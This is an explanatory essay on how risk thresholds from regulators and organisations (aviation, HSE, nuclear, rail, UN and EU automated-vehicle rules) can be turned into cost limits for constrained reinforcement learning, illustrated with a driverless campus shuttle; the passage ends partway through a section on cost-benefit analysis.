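# Using regulatory and organisational risk thresholds in safe reinforcement learning

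## How a risk threshold enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns, by trial and error, which actions earn the highest score. Safe reinforcement learning trains such a system to do its task well while keeping some measured harm below a limit. The limit is a number that somebody has to supply. Regulators, standards bodies and companies already set similar numbers for aircraft, vehicles and industrial plants, such as tolerable accident rates and maximum failure probabilities for a design. Turning one of these thresholds into a parameter in a reinforcement learning program takes several steps, and the training algorithms perform only one of them.

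### A shuttle that learns to drive

A driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a campus can be trained by reinforcement learning. Several times a second, its computer reads the sensors and assembles a description of the shuttle's position, its speed, and the people and vehicles nearby, which is called the state. The computer then selects an action, such as braking or steering left, and the situation changes to a new state. After each step, the designers' software calculates a number called the reward, for instance one point whenever the shuttle reaches a stop on time. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. During training, the shuttle runs many times, usually in a simulator, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Because traffic is random, the same policy earns different totals on different trips, so the algorithms maximise the expected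 total, which is the average over many trips.

If punctuality earns enough points, a policy that brushes past pedestrians can score very well. Safe reinforcement learning therefore keeps a second number, the cost, which records harm or rule-breaking and stays separate from the reward. The shuttle's cost might be 1 at every step in which it comes within half a metre of a pedestrian, and 0 at every other step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a yes-or-no cost of this sort, and they recommend the constrained Markov decision process as the field's standard framework. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before.) The problem reads:

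$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the cost limit. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$.

A limit on expected cost does not restrict how the cost is spread across trips. With trips of 1,000 steps and $d = 25$, one shuttle might spend 25 steps too close to a pedestrian on every trip, while another might spend 250 such steps on one trip in ten and none on the rest. Both average 25 steps per trip, so both meet the limit exactly. Other risk measures, such as conditional value at risk (the average cost over a set share of trips with the highest costs), differ between the two shuttles.

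### Bounding the probability of a disaster

For a fatal collision, an average count per trip is an odd thing to bound, and the natural quantity is the probability that the event happens at all. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, put the problem in that form. Some states are fatal, the risk of a policy is the probability of ever entering one, and the algorithm looks for the best policy whose risk stays below a threshold. Writing $\delta$ for the largest tolerated probability:

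$$\Pr{}_{\pi}\big(\text{the system enters a dangerous state}\big) \le \delta$$

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, showed that this is a special case of the first form. The trip ends when the shuttle enters a dangerous state, which incurs a cost of 1 exactly once. The total cost is then 1 on trips with a disaster and 0 on all others, so its expected value equals the probability of a disaster, and $\delta$ takes the place of $d$. However, many algorithms discount, meaning they shrink costs that occur later in the trip. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the discounted figure may be lower than the true probability and is never higher. A policy can therefore appear to satisfy $\delta$ when its true probability of disaster exceeds it.

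They tested the method on a six-by-six grid with dangerous squares along two edges, where a move goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.21. They set the risk threshold at 0.13. The policy that ignored risk had a mean value of 0.46, but the risk from two ordinary squares exceeded the threshold. The least risky policy had a mean value of 0.442. Their algorithm starts from the least risky policy and increases the weight on reward until the risk from some square crosses the threshold. It found a policy between the least risky one and the one that ignored risk, and this policy kept the risk from every ordinary square within the threshold.

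The risk limit $\delta$ is different from the test error probability $\varepsilon$, which is the chance that a statistical test passes a policy that breaks the limit. Suppose the rule allows a collision on at most 1 trip in 1,000, so $\delta = 0.001$, but a trained policy collides on 2 trips in 1,000. If a tester runs 1,000 trips and passes the policy when none ends in a collision, the policy passes with probability $0.998^{1000}$, or about 13.5 per cent. Running 2,000 trips instead lowers $\varepsilon$ to about 1.8 per cent but does not change $\delta$. A regulator who tolerates an $\varepsilon$ of 5 per cent is therefore still limiting collisions to 1 trip in 1,000.

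Papers use $\delta$ for different quantities, which makes them easy to confuse. *Safety by Design* (2026) calls $\delta$ a "confidence parameter", which sounds like a property of a test, but defines it as the tolerated probability of an unsafe outcome. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), $\delta$ is the cost budget $d$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses $\delta$ for a margin in a training formula and $\epsilon$ for a label that marks a run as safe. Anyone who copies a value of $\delta$ from one paper into another should first check what it measures.

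Even with a small $\varepsilon$, a system can be wrong about whether it meets a limit if it has learned the wrong cost function. Li and colleagues studied systems that must infer the cost function from comparisons between pairs of runs. The usual statistical model for such comparisons tends to infer a symmetric distribution of costs, but real costs have a long tail of very bad runs because one collision tends to lead to another. The model therefore underestimates the average cost. On a simulated task with a limit of 40, a policy trained with this model met the limit according to the learned cost function, but its true average cost settled at 50.78. Longer testing would not have exposed the fault if the testers had scored the runs with the same learned cost function.

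### A price or a quantity

Instead of setting a limit, a designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for every dangerous step. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a suite of simulated robot tasks, compares the two approaches using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training, and reckless driving is still profitable if trips pay well enough. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

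A limit fixes the amount of harm allowed and lets the weight given to harm adjust, whereas a penalty fixes the weight and lets the amount vary. Only the limit resembles a regulator's rule. A rule that permits a certain number of injuries per million kilometres does not specify how many punctual arrivals an injury is worth, but choosing a penalty requires deciding that. The amount of harm that a given penalty produces also depends on the timetable, the traffic and the training method. Ray and colleagues raise the practical objection that nobody can work out which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety before running the algorithm.

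*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of tasks that a system must solve from camera images, shows how erratic the correspondence between penalty and cost is. It reports results for the same algorithm trained with the penalty at different scales. On the Precipice Plunge task, a tenfold increase in the penalty cut the cost from 408 to 2.3 and the reward from 610 to 197. On Collateral Damage, the same increase cut the cost only from 41 to 25. *Position* (2025), which urges deep learning researchers to prefer constraints to fixed penalties, argues that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own, while a constraint level is in the units of the quantity it constrains.

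Geibel and Wysotzki show that, when reward and risk share the same discounting, their weighted method gives the same policies as a suitable negative reward for entering a dangerous state. A correct penalty may well exist, then, but a risk limit changes which number a human has to choose in advance and defend afterwards. A probability of collision is much easier to defend in public than an exchange rate between collisions and punctuality. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant whose reward is its yield, and find it inappropriate to fold the harm from an explosion into that yield when human lives are at stake.

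Unlike a penalty on every unit of harm, a limit gives no incentive to reduce harm further once it is met, so an algorithm that maximises reward will tend to cause as much harm as the limit allows. Li and colleagues trained reference policies with access to the true costs on six robot tasks, with limits from 5 to 40, and every policy finished within 5 per cent of its limit, some slightly above it. Ray and colleagues defend the lack of incentive below the limit, arguing that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point past which the system does not become meaningfully safer. That fairly describes a well-chosen limit, but if it is too generous, training will produce very nearly as much harm as the limit permits.

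### Where the number comes from

Researchers say little about where the values of $d$ and $\delta$ come from, although much depends on them. Geibel calls his threshold "user specified". Ray and colleagues call theirs "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that people choose before training begins. Their Safety Gym environments supply the costs but deliberately leave the threshold to the human designer. In their own experiments, they set $d = 25$ for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows an average of 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. They list this value in a paragraph of hyperparameters, alongside the network and batch sizes, and do not explain why they chose 25 rather than 10 or 50.

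A cost limit of 25 is unobjectionable as a benchmark setting, since researchers comparing algorithms need a common limit and its exact value hardly matters. But the limit does affect how much reward an algorithm earns. Averaged over the 18 constrained environments, the version of a standard algorithm that stayed close to the limit earned 24 per cent of the reward that the unconstrained version earned. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still reports 25 as the native cost limit of Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym.

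Researchers who use a limit other than 25 usually do so to keep the task interesting. Li and colleagues scale their limits with task difficulty, from 5 for simulated walking and running to 20, 35 and 40 for progressively harder navigation. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, has an adjustable safety bound to make tasks easier or harder. Both approaches are sensible for comparing algorithms, but neither is based on how much harm is acceptable. A licensing authority would want a better reason than a junction's difficulty to double the number of collisions permitted there.

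In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive threshold such as 25 confuses the specification of the problem with a setting of the algorithm, and that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in a truly safety-critical application. They would set the limit at zero and reserve positive limits for things like battery use. The first argument is hard to dispute for the benchmarks, but the second is difficult to apply in a random environment. Their guarantee of reaching zero cost holds when a zero-cost policy exists, and for a shuttle among pedestrians who may step off the kerb at any moment, the only such policy may be not to drive at all. Geibel and Wysotzki argue instead that error states generally cannot be ruled out completely and that the risk should at least be controllable. A limit of zero is right for some harms, but it is still a choice of risk level and needs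 to be justified like any other.

A threshold can also be taken from data. *FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller that adjusts how a mobile network shares its radio capacity among groups of users. It treats a situation as risky when forecast service quality falls below one boundary or a computed risk score rises above another, and in risky situations it blocks commands that would reduce capacity. Unlike $d$, these boundaries classify situations rather than cap a total cost. They are set at quantiles of the project's own records, so that 35 per cent of the records fall below the quality boundary and 35 per cent exceed the risk boundary. This method is reproducible and requires no judgement about users, but it means that about a third of the reference records count as high-risk however good or bad the network was. An earlier version of the controller applied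 the same quantiles to a different set of records and got a risk boundary of 0.199, less than half the final version's 0.443.

A survey of the field suggests these cases are typical. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk. They note that researchers often leave it to experts in each domain to determine the correct reward values and criteria.

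### Who decides what is acceptable

Safety engineers approach the same gap through the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Developers in many industries must produce one. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) sketches a safety case for systems that keep learning while in use. Its main claim, that the system is "acceptably safe", rests on four others: the system is in a safe configuration; it can change its behaviour safely as it learns; if it cannot, it can move safely to a fallback state; and the fallback state is itself safe. For the shuttle, the fallback might be a slow stop at the side of the road.

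All of this depends on the word "acceptably", which Bragg and Habli leave for others to define. They attach two questions to the top claim. The first is who the users and wider stakeholders are and what they value, and the second is what is acceptable to them. They acknowledge that these questions are hard, because people disagree about trade-offs between safety, privacy and liberty, and it is unclear whose values a machine should embody. They also ask whether it is enough for a system's benefits to outweigh its risks. Erring on the side of caution does not solve the problem, since they think excessive constraints might under some conditions make a system less safe overall, for instance by preventing it from learning the safest action.

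Later work in this tradition makes the process more orderly but still takes its thresholds as given. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out six stages of assurance, from scoping to deployment. The safety requirements enter at the first stage from the safety process for the whole system, and the method assumes that they are correct. In the worked example, a small delivery vehicle, one threshold has a stated basis. A hazard analysis found that about 20 time steps in an unsafe zone could put the cargo at substantial risk, so the requirement caps the time at 20 steps. The collision requirement is weaker. It exists because recovering a damaged vehicle endangers the operators, but nothing explains its figure of 0.1. It is also loosely worded, saying that the vehicle will not hit the obstacle "with probability of 0.1". This presumably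 means a collision probability of at most 0.1, but taken literally it could mean a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the obstacle.

An institution that wants its own threshold to govern the shuttle therefore has six jobs to do, and the order matters because each needs the result of the one before:

1. Find or set the level. How often may the shuttle injure someone, over what distance or period, and on whose authority?
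2. Write the constraint function, the code that turns a situation and an action into a cost. "Keep a safe distance" has to become metres, seconds and a rule for who counts as nearby.
3. Choose the risk measure: an average, a probability, or something that looks only at the worst trips.
4. Convert the published figure, perhaps injuries per million kilometres, into a $d$ or $\delta$ for the trips that the simulator runs.
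5. Train a policy that earns as much reward as it can within that limit.
6. Gather evidence that the finished policy meets the limit, with $\varepsilon$ stated, and return to the earlier steps when the evidence or the traffic changes.

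## Finding the risk level that regulators already require

The designers of the campus shuttle can start from the risk acceptance criteria that regulators have published for decades. These are rules for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some are absolute limits, such as a maximum chance of death per year. Others are comparative and require the new system to be at least as safe as a reference, such as an existing railway or a careful driver. The rest use open wording, such as "acceptable" or "unreasonable" risk, which someone must then interpret. Only an absolute limit comes with a number, and a designer can easily misapply that number without knowing how the regulator arrived at it.

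### Absolute limits

The best-known figure comes from aviation. Under the US airworthiness rule 14 CFR 25.1309, a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024), defines this as a probability of about $10^{-9}$ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour.

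European regulators use the same figure, and their guidance, AMC 25.1309, explains its origin. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had historically happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. Officials decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave $10^{-7}$ per flight hour for all system failures together. Nobody can check such a total until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft, so the officials assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

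$$\underbrace{10^{-6}}_{\text{serious accidents per hour}} \times \underbrace{0.1}_{\text{share due to systems}} \div \underbrace{100}_{\text{failure conditions}} = 10^{-9}$$

The guidance describes its assumption of 100 failure conditions as arbitrary, so the $10^{-9}$ figure is an old accident rate divided by a guess. The figure applies to one failure condition. It would be 100 times too strict as a limit for all of an aircraft's systems together, which are allowed $10^{-7}$ in total. Allowing a single learned component that whole total would be 100 times too lax.

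British regulators limit the risk to a person rather than the failure rate of a machine. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed its limits in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988) and applied them to workplaces generally in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per year as the most that any substantial group of workers should face. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE calls an annual risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between the limit and that level, HSE relies mainly on the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* set a basic level of 1 in 10,000 and an objective of 1 in a million for a person's annual risk of death from accidents at a nuclear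 site.

HSE based the workers' limit on the risks that people in the most dangerous ordinary occupations already faced. It used its judgement to set the limit for the public ten times stricter. HSE defended 1 in a million by comparing it with the background risk of death from all causes, which is about 1 in 100 per year when averaged over a lifetime.

These limits are the maximum tolerable risk, and few employers come close to them. The average British worker's risk of a fatal accident is now roughly 1 in 250,000 per year. Training tends to produce a system whose risk is close to the limit, so if a designer set $d$ from the 1-in-1,000 figure, a workplace robot could meet the limit and still be about 250 times as dangerous as the average job.

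In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that people living near a reactor should bear no significant additional risk, and it defined "significant" relative to existing risks. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk that Americans face from all other accidents. A parallel goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. At the accident rate of the time, about 5 deaths per 10,000 people per year, the first goal works out at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per year, or 1 in 2 million.

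A risk limit defined as a ratio changes whenever the reference risk changes. By 2022 the US rate of accidental death had risen to nearly 7 per 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses, so a literal reading of the goal would now allow reactors to be about a third more dangerous than in 1986. Anyone who borrows such a criterion should use reference data from a fixed year.

### At least as safe as what?

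French railways use a comparative principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). As worded in the European rail standard EN 50126 (1999), it requires a new guided transport system to offer a level of risk globally at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system. France has since applied a near-identical principle to automated road transport.

The word "globally" lets a designer trade one hazard against another. A driverless metro may trap more hands in its doors than the old trains did if it prevents enough harm elsewhere. This suits a constrained Markov decision process, whose cost limit also caps a total without regard to its composition, but somebody must first decide how many trapped hands count as one death. GAMAB also needs a predecessor with a usable accident record, and the first system of its kind has none. (Aircraft collision avoidance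 has a comparative measure of its own, the risk ratio, which compares the probability of a near mid-air collision with and without the system.)

For driverless vehicles, the usual reference is a careful human driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better with them than without them. Robotaxis that drive as well as a careful human would meet the first aim, but could miss the second if they drew enough passengers away from trains to increase road deaths.

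The United Nations has adopted nearly the same reference. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. Supporters include China, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the United States, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the central principle, that the system must pose no unreasonable risk to safety and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Manufacturers must demonstrate this in a safety case, the structured argument that Bragg and Habli sketched for learning systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) contrasts this approach with prescribing fixed test procedures.

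The rules consist of two instruments with different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object, so the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties do so. UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect only where a country writes it into national law. The United States almost certainly will not do so, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley.

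Carmakers and consumer advocates both complained that the careful driver standard lacks measurable criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supported adopting the rules but told the US road safety regulator that the standard defines no baseline and no way to demonstrate equivalence. It asked for measurable criteria tied to particular driving scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026) accepted the comparison with a careful driver as a foundation but called it insufficient without objective evaluation criteria. The two groups usually want different things from a regulator, so they are probably right that the standard cannot be measured.

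Guidance written since then has resolved little. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that treats the careful driver as a "general concept" and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it, allowing for national differences. Manufacturers may combine several approaches, and the proposal does not presume that any is better. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises papers for an October 2026 working-group session, in which British officials pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them.

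One approach starts from crash statistics and removes the drivers who were drunk, exhausted or speeding. The analyst must also remove the hours those people drove, which crash records do not contain. The result is a rate, which could serve as $d$ or $\delta$. The other approach models what a careful driver would do in a given situation. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, includes such a model for when another car cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If that driver would have avoided the collision, the automated system should avoid it too. The result is a pass or fail for each situation rather than a rate, so it belongs in the constraint function.

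### Risk that is "unreasonable" or "acceptable"

The other half of the UN principle, freedom from unreasonable risk, is vaguer still. According to Sidley, the manufacturer must argue in the safety case that any residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures) falls below the threshold of unreasonable risk, but the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. It does contain some absolute statements, for example that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision".

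The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to that sentence because sensors become obscured, other road users behave unpredictably, and a vehicle cannot stop instantly. It would prefer to judge collisions by whether the risk was unreasonable. This is a sensible answer to an impossible requirement, but "unreasonable" has no baseline, which is also the Alliance's complaint about the careful driver. ISO 26262, one of the engineering standards that the Alliance cites in support, defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", which an engineer cannot compute.

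The engineering body SAE made a narrower proposal in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A performance problem found after deployment would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed such a risk within the conditions for which the vehicle was designed. A cost function can record frequency and severity, but the proposal does not set a threshold for either.

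In the United States, "unreasonable risk" has legal force because it is part of the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety. Consumer Reports notes that regulators mostly interpret the term through defect and noncompliance cases, and that oversight relies on investigating vehicles already on the road. This standard can lead to a recall, but it gives designers little to train a system against before deployment. Consumer Reports also warns that, without independent evaluation, the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system is safe enough.

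The European Union's AI Act uses similar language for a much wider range of systems. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management process through which the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgement first. The Act sets no acceptable level, but Article 9 also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so in effect the provider must choose a number. Setting the threshold in advance matters because a provider that picks it after seeing the test results can pass almost any system.

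The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of them would not apply to the shuttle anyway, because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval law.

### One death in ten million hours

That approval law is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, including shuttles that serve a predefined area. Its binding text requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account, where available, accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art in technology. A footnote to the words "existing accident data" gives an "indicative" criterion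 of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation as an example, based on EU data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. This criterion "could be considered" when a system first comes to market.

A fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each running ten hours a day, would accumulate 3.65 million hours a year. At exactly $10^{-7}$ per hour, it would kill someone about once every 2.7 years.

The Commission's calculation is not in the footnote, but the figure can be roughly checked. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year. At $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, that would mean 200 billion hours of driving a year, or nearly two hours a day for each of the EU's roughly 300 million motor vehicles. Most cars are driven less than that, so the footnote's figure is probably somewhat stricter than the true average for European traffic. Because it is rounded to an order of magnitude, it is too imprecise to judge whether a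 vehicle achieves 0.9 or $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$.

Manufacturers do not have to use it. The same footnote permits other metrics and methods if the manufacturer can show an absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. Manufacturers must still meet a comparative standard, because the regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

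Two years later, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, explained the footnote in voluntary guidance. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) calls the footnote "merely one example" of how to use accident data. Manufacturers may instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or measure injuries, collisions or the energy of impacts. They may even use a qualitative criterion. Where good data are missing, they may ask the approval authority to accept one based on expert judgement.

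Ciuffo and colleagues also point out that the number is an average for the whole transport system, so it does not reflect any particular vehicle or setting. They pair each automated service with a human-driven one: robotaxis with taxis, goods vehicles running between hubs with trucks, and shuttles with buses. By that reasoning, the campus shuttle's designers should look for bus data from similar roads before settling for a figure that includes cars and trucks.

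More seriously, the figure leaves out careful drivers and the state of the art. Aggregate crash records include reckless drivers and old vehicles without modern safety equipment, and fatal crashes are especially unrepresentative of how careful people drive. A manufacturer that adopts $10^{-7}$ unchanged therefore considers only one of the three things the binding text lists. Ciuffo and colleagues still consider the number usable for market introduction, but they suggest a stricter threshold to make up for the missing information. They add that the public tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less than crashes by ordinary ones, and that tightening the criterion over time may be good practice.

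The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) amends Articles 1 to 3 and Annex III of the regulation and adds an Annex V on automated valet parking. It leaves unchanged the definition of unreasonable risk and Annex II, which contains the footnote. The new annex adds a much stricter rule for valet parking. At speeds of up to 30 km/h, the vehicle must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross its path or stand in it. This is close to the zero limit that Wagner and colleagues recommend, and it is plausible in a car park because a slow vehicle can usually stop in time.

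### Five facts to record about a threshold

Two thresholds with the same number can mean very different things. Before using a threshold in training, a designer should record which harm it covers, the unit of exposure, who is exposed, whether it applies to the whole system or one part, and whether it is binding.

Aviation's total for system failures and the figure in the EU footnote are both $10^{-7}$ per hour, but the aviation figure is for serious accidents, each of which may kill hundreds of people, while the footnote's is for deaths. An hourly limit also allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. At $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h is allowed 5 deaths per billion kilometres, while a truck averaging 80 km/h is allowed 1.25.

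A fleet's hourly rate also does not determine the risk to any one person. Suppose a commuter rides alone for 300 hours a year in shuttles that exactly meet the footnote's figure. Even if every death were a passenger's, the commuter's annual risk would be 3 in 100,000, between HSE's two lines for the public. The risk to someone who crosses the shuttle's route every day depends on how many shuttles pass, which the hourly rate does not limit.

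The table records the five facts for the main criteria.

| Criterion | Harm counted | Unit of exposure | Who is exposed | Whole or part | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, $10^{-9}$ | Catastrophic failure condition | Flight hour | Mainly people aboard | One failure condition | The number is guidance; "extremely improbable" is law |
| HSE, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Death | Year | An individual worker; an individual member of the public | Whole activity | Guidance |
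| US nuclear goals, 0.1% | Prompt death; cancer death | Year | People living near the plant | Whole plant | Policy statement |
| GAMAB | Overall harm | Same as the reference system | Passengers, staff and third parties | Whole system | Through French national rules |
| UN careful driver | Not set | Not set | Vehicle users and other road users | Whole driving system | Once Regulation No. 185 is in force |
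| EU footnote, $10^{-7}$ | Death | Hour of vehicle operation | Occupants and other road users | Whole driving system | No |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Not set | Anyone the system affects | Each hazard and the whole system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The last column affects what a company can claim. A manufacturer does not comply with EU law just by training its shuttle to $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, because the law requires a justified comparison with similar services and the footnote only gives an example of one. Where an entry reads "not set", the designer has to choose the missing quantity and should record it as the company's own decision, so that nobody mistakes it for the regulator's.

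## Setting a risk level where no rule gives a number

The UN's careful driver standard and the EU's AI Act both leave the level of risk open, so designers often have to choose it themselves. In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues compared three ways to do this. A designer can infer a level from the risks people already accept, rely on professional judgement, or calculate one by formal analysis, usually by weighing costs against benefits. Another option is public deliberation, in which ordinary people hear evidence and debate the choice.

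### Copying the risks that people already accept

Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that accident statistics show how much risk society will accept. He assumed that, through trial and error, society had already reached a roughly optimal balance between the benefits and risks of each established technology. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person per year, then compared activities such as hunting, smoking, driving and electricity generation. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose than from those imposed on them. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

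For the campus shuttle, this suggests two limits, because passengers choose to board but pedestrians have not chosen to share the path with a driverless vehicle. The designers would need to record harm to each group as a separate cost and set a much lower limit for pedestrians. It is uncertain how much lower that limit should be, since Starr's factor is 1,000, while the HSE limits for workers and the public differ by a factor of 10.

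Starr's method is easy to apply, and it relies on what people do when their own lives are at stake. HSE reasoned similarly when it based its limit for workers on the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. But people put up with many risks because they do not know about them or cannot avoid them, which is hardly acceptance. The balance that Starr's method assumes is also doubtful. *Risk Within Reason* describes society's management of risk as deeply flawed, with too little effort spent on voluntary risks such as driving and too much on unlikely but conspicuous ones. If that is right, a designer who copies the accepted risk of driving is copying a level that is too high.

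Otway and Cohen (1975) point out in *Revealed Preferences*, their commentary on Starr, that surveys are the other way to find out what people accept. Fischhoff and other psychologists ran one in 1978, asking people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought that most of them should be safer, which counts against the idea that people accept existing risks. Their answers also depended on how much dread a hazard inspired and how unfamiliar it seemed, neither of which a death rate measures. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed both kinds of evidence and doubted that anyone could identify a single socially acceptable threshold.

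### Leaving it to professionals

Most engineering limits come from professional judgement. For example, people who understood the cargo of the delivery vehicle described earlier set its cap of 20 time steps in an unsafe zone. Professionals can set limits quickly, even with poor data, and can account for details that no formula includes.

Engineers' expertise covers facts better than values. An engineer may know how often a shuttle will brake too late, but can't determine from that alone how many late stops to accept for a faster timetable. Engineers also usually work for the client who wants the faster timetable. And because they often don't write down their reasoning, outsiders who disagree with it find it hard to challenge.

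Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods was adequate alone. They also questioned the search for a universal level of acceptable risk. They argued that people choose between options and accept whatever risk comes with the best one. A risk that is acceptable when every alternative is worse can therefore become unacceptable when a safer option is available at little extra cost.

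With constrained reinforcement learning, the shuttle's designers could train five policies, each with a different value of $d$, and measure their punctuality and injury rates. Whoever sets the risk level could then choose a policy by comparing these results, which is much easier than choosing a probability in the abstract.

### Costs, benefits and gross disproportion

To choose between those shuttles by cost-benefit analysis, the company needs to put a price on harm. The usual price for a death is the value of a statistical life, which British regulators call the value of preventing a fatality. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer would die, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million. This figure describes what people will pay for small reductions in risk,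 not the price at which anyone would sell their life.

Cost-benefit analysis forces its users to write down their assumptions, which others can then challenge. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* calls it very likely the most widely used economic method for judging technologies in the United States, and blames its bad results on biased users. That defence is only partly convincing, because willingness to pay depends on income, so even an honest analyst can value safety less in a poor district unless the regulator sets one value for everybody. Some harms, such as the loss of privacy, also have no agreed price.

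British law deliberately favours safety in the comparison. Under the ALARP duty, an employer may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Under the judgment, as quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them".

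UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view from an association of pipeline operators, expresses the test as a ratio. A company may reject a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a disproportion factor, $k$. For the shuttle, let $R(d)$ be the most money that any policy can earn in a year while causing at most $d$ expected deaths, and let $V$ be the value of preventing one death. The company must tighten the limit from $d$ to a lower value $d'$ if

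$$\frac{R(d)-R(d')}{V\,(d-d')} \le k$$

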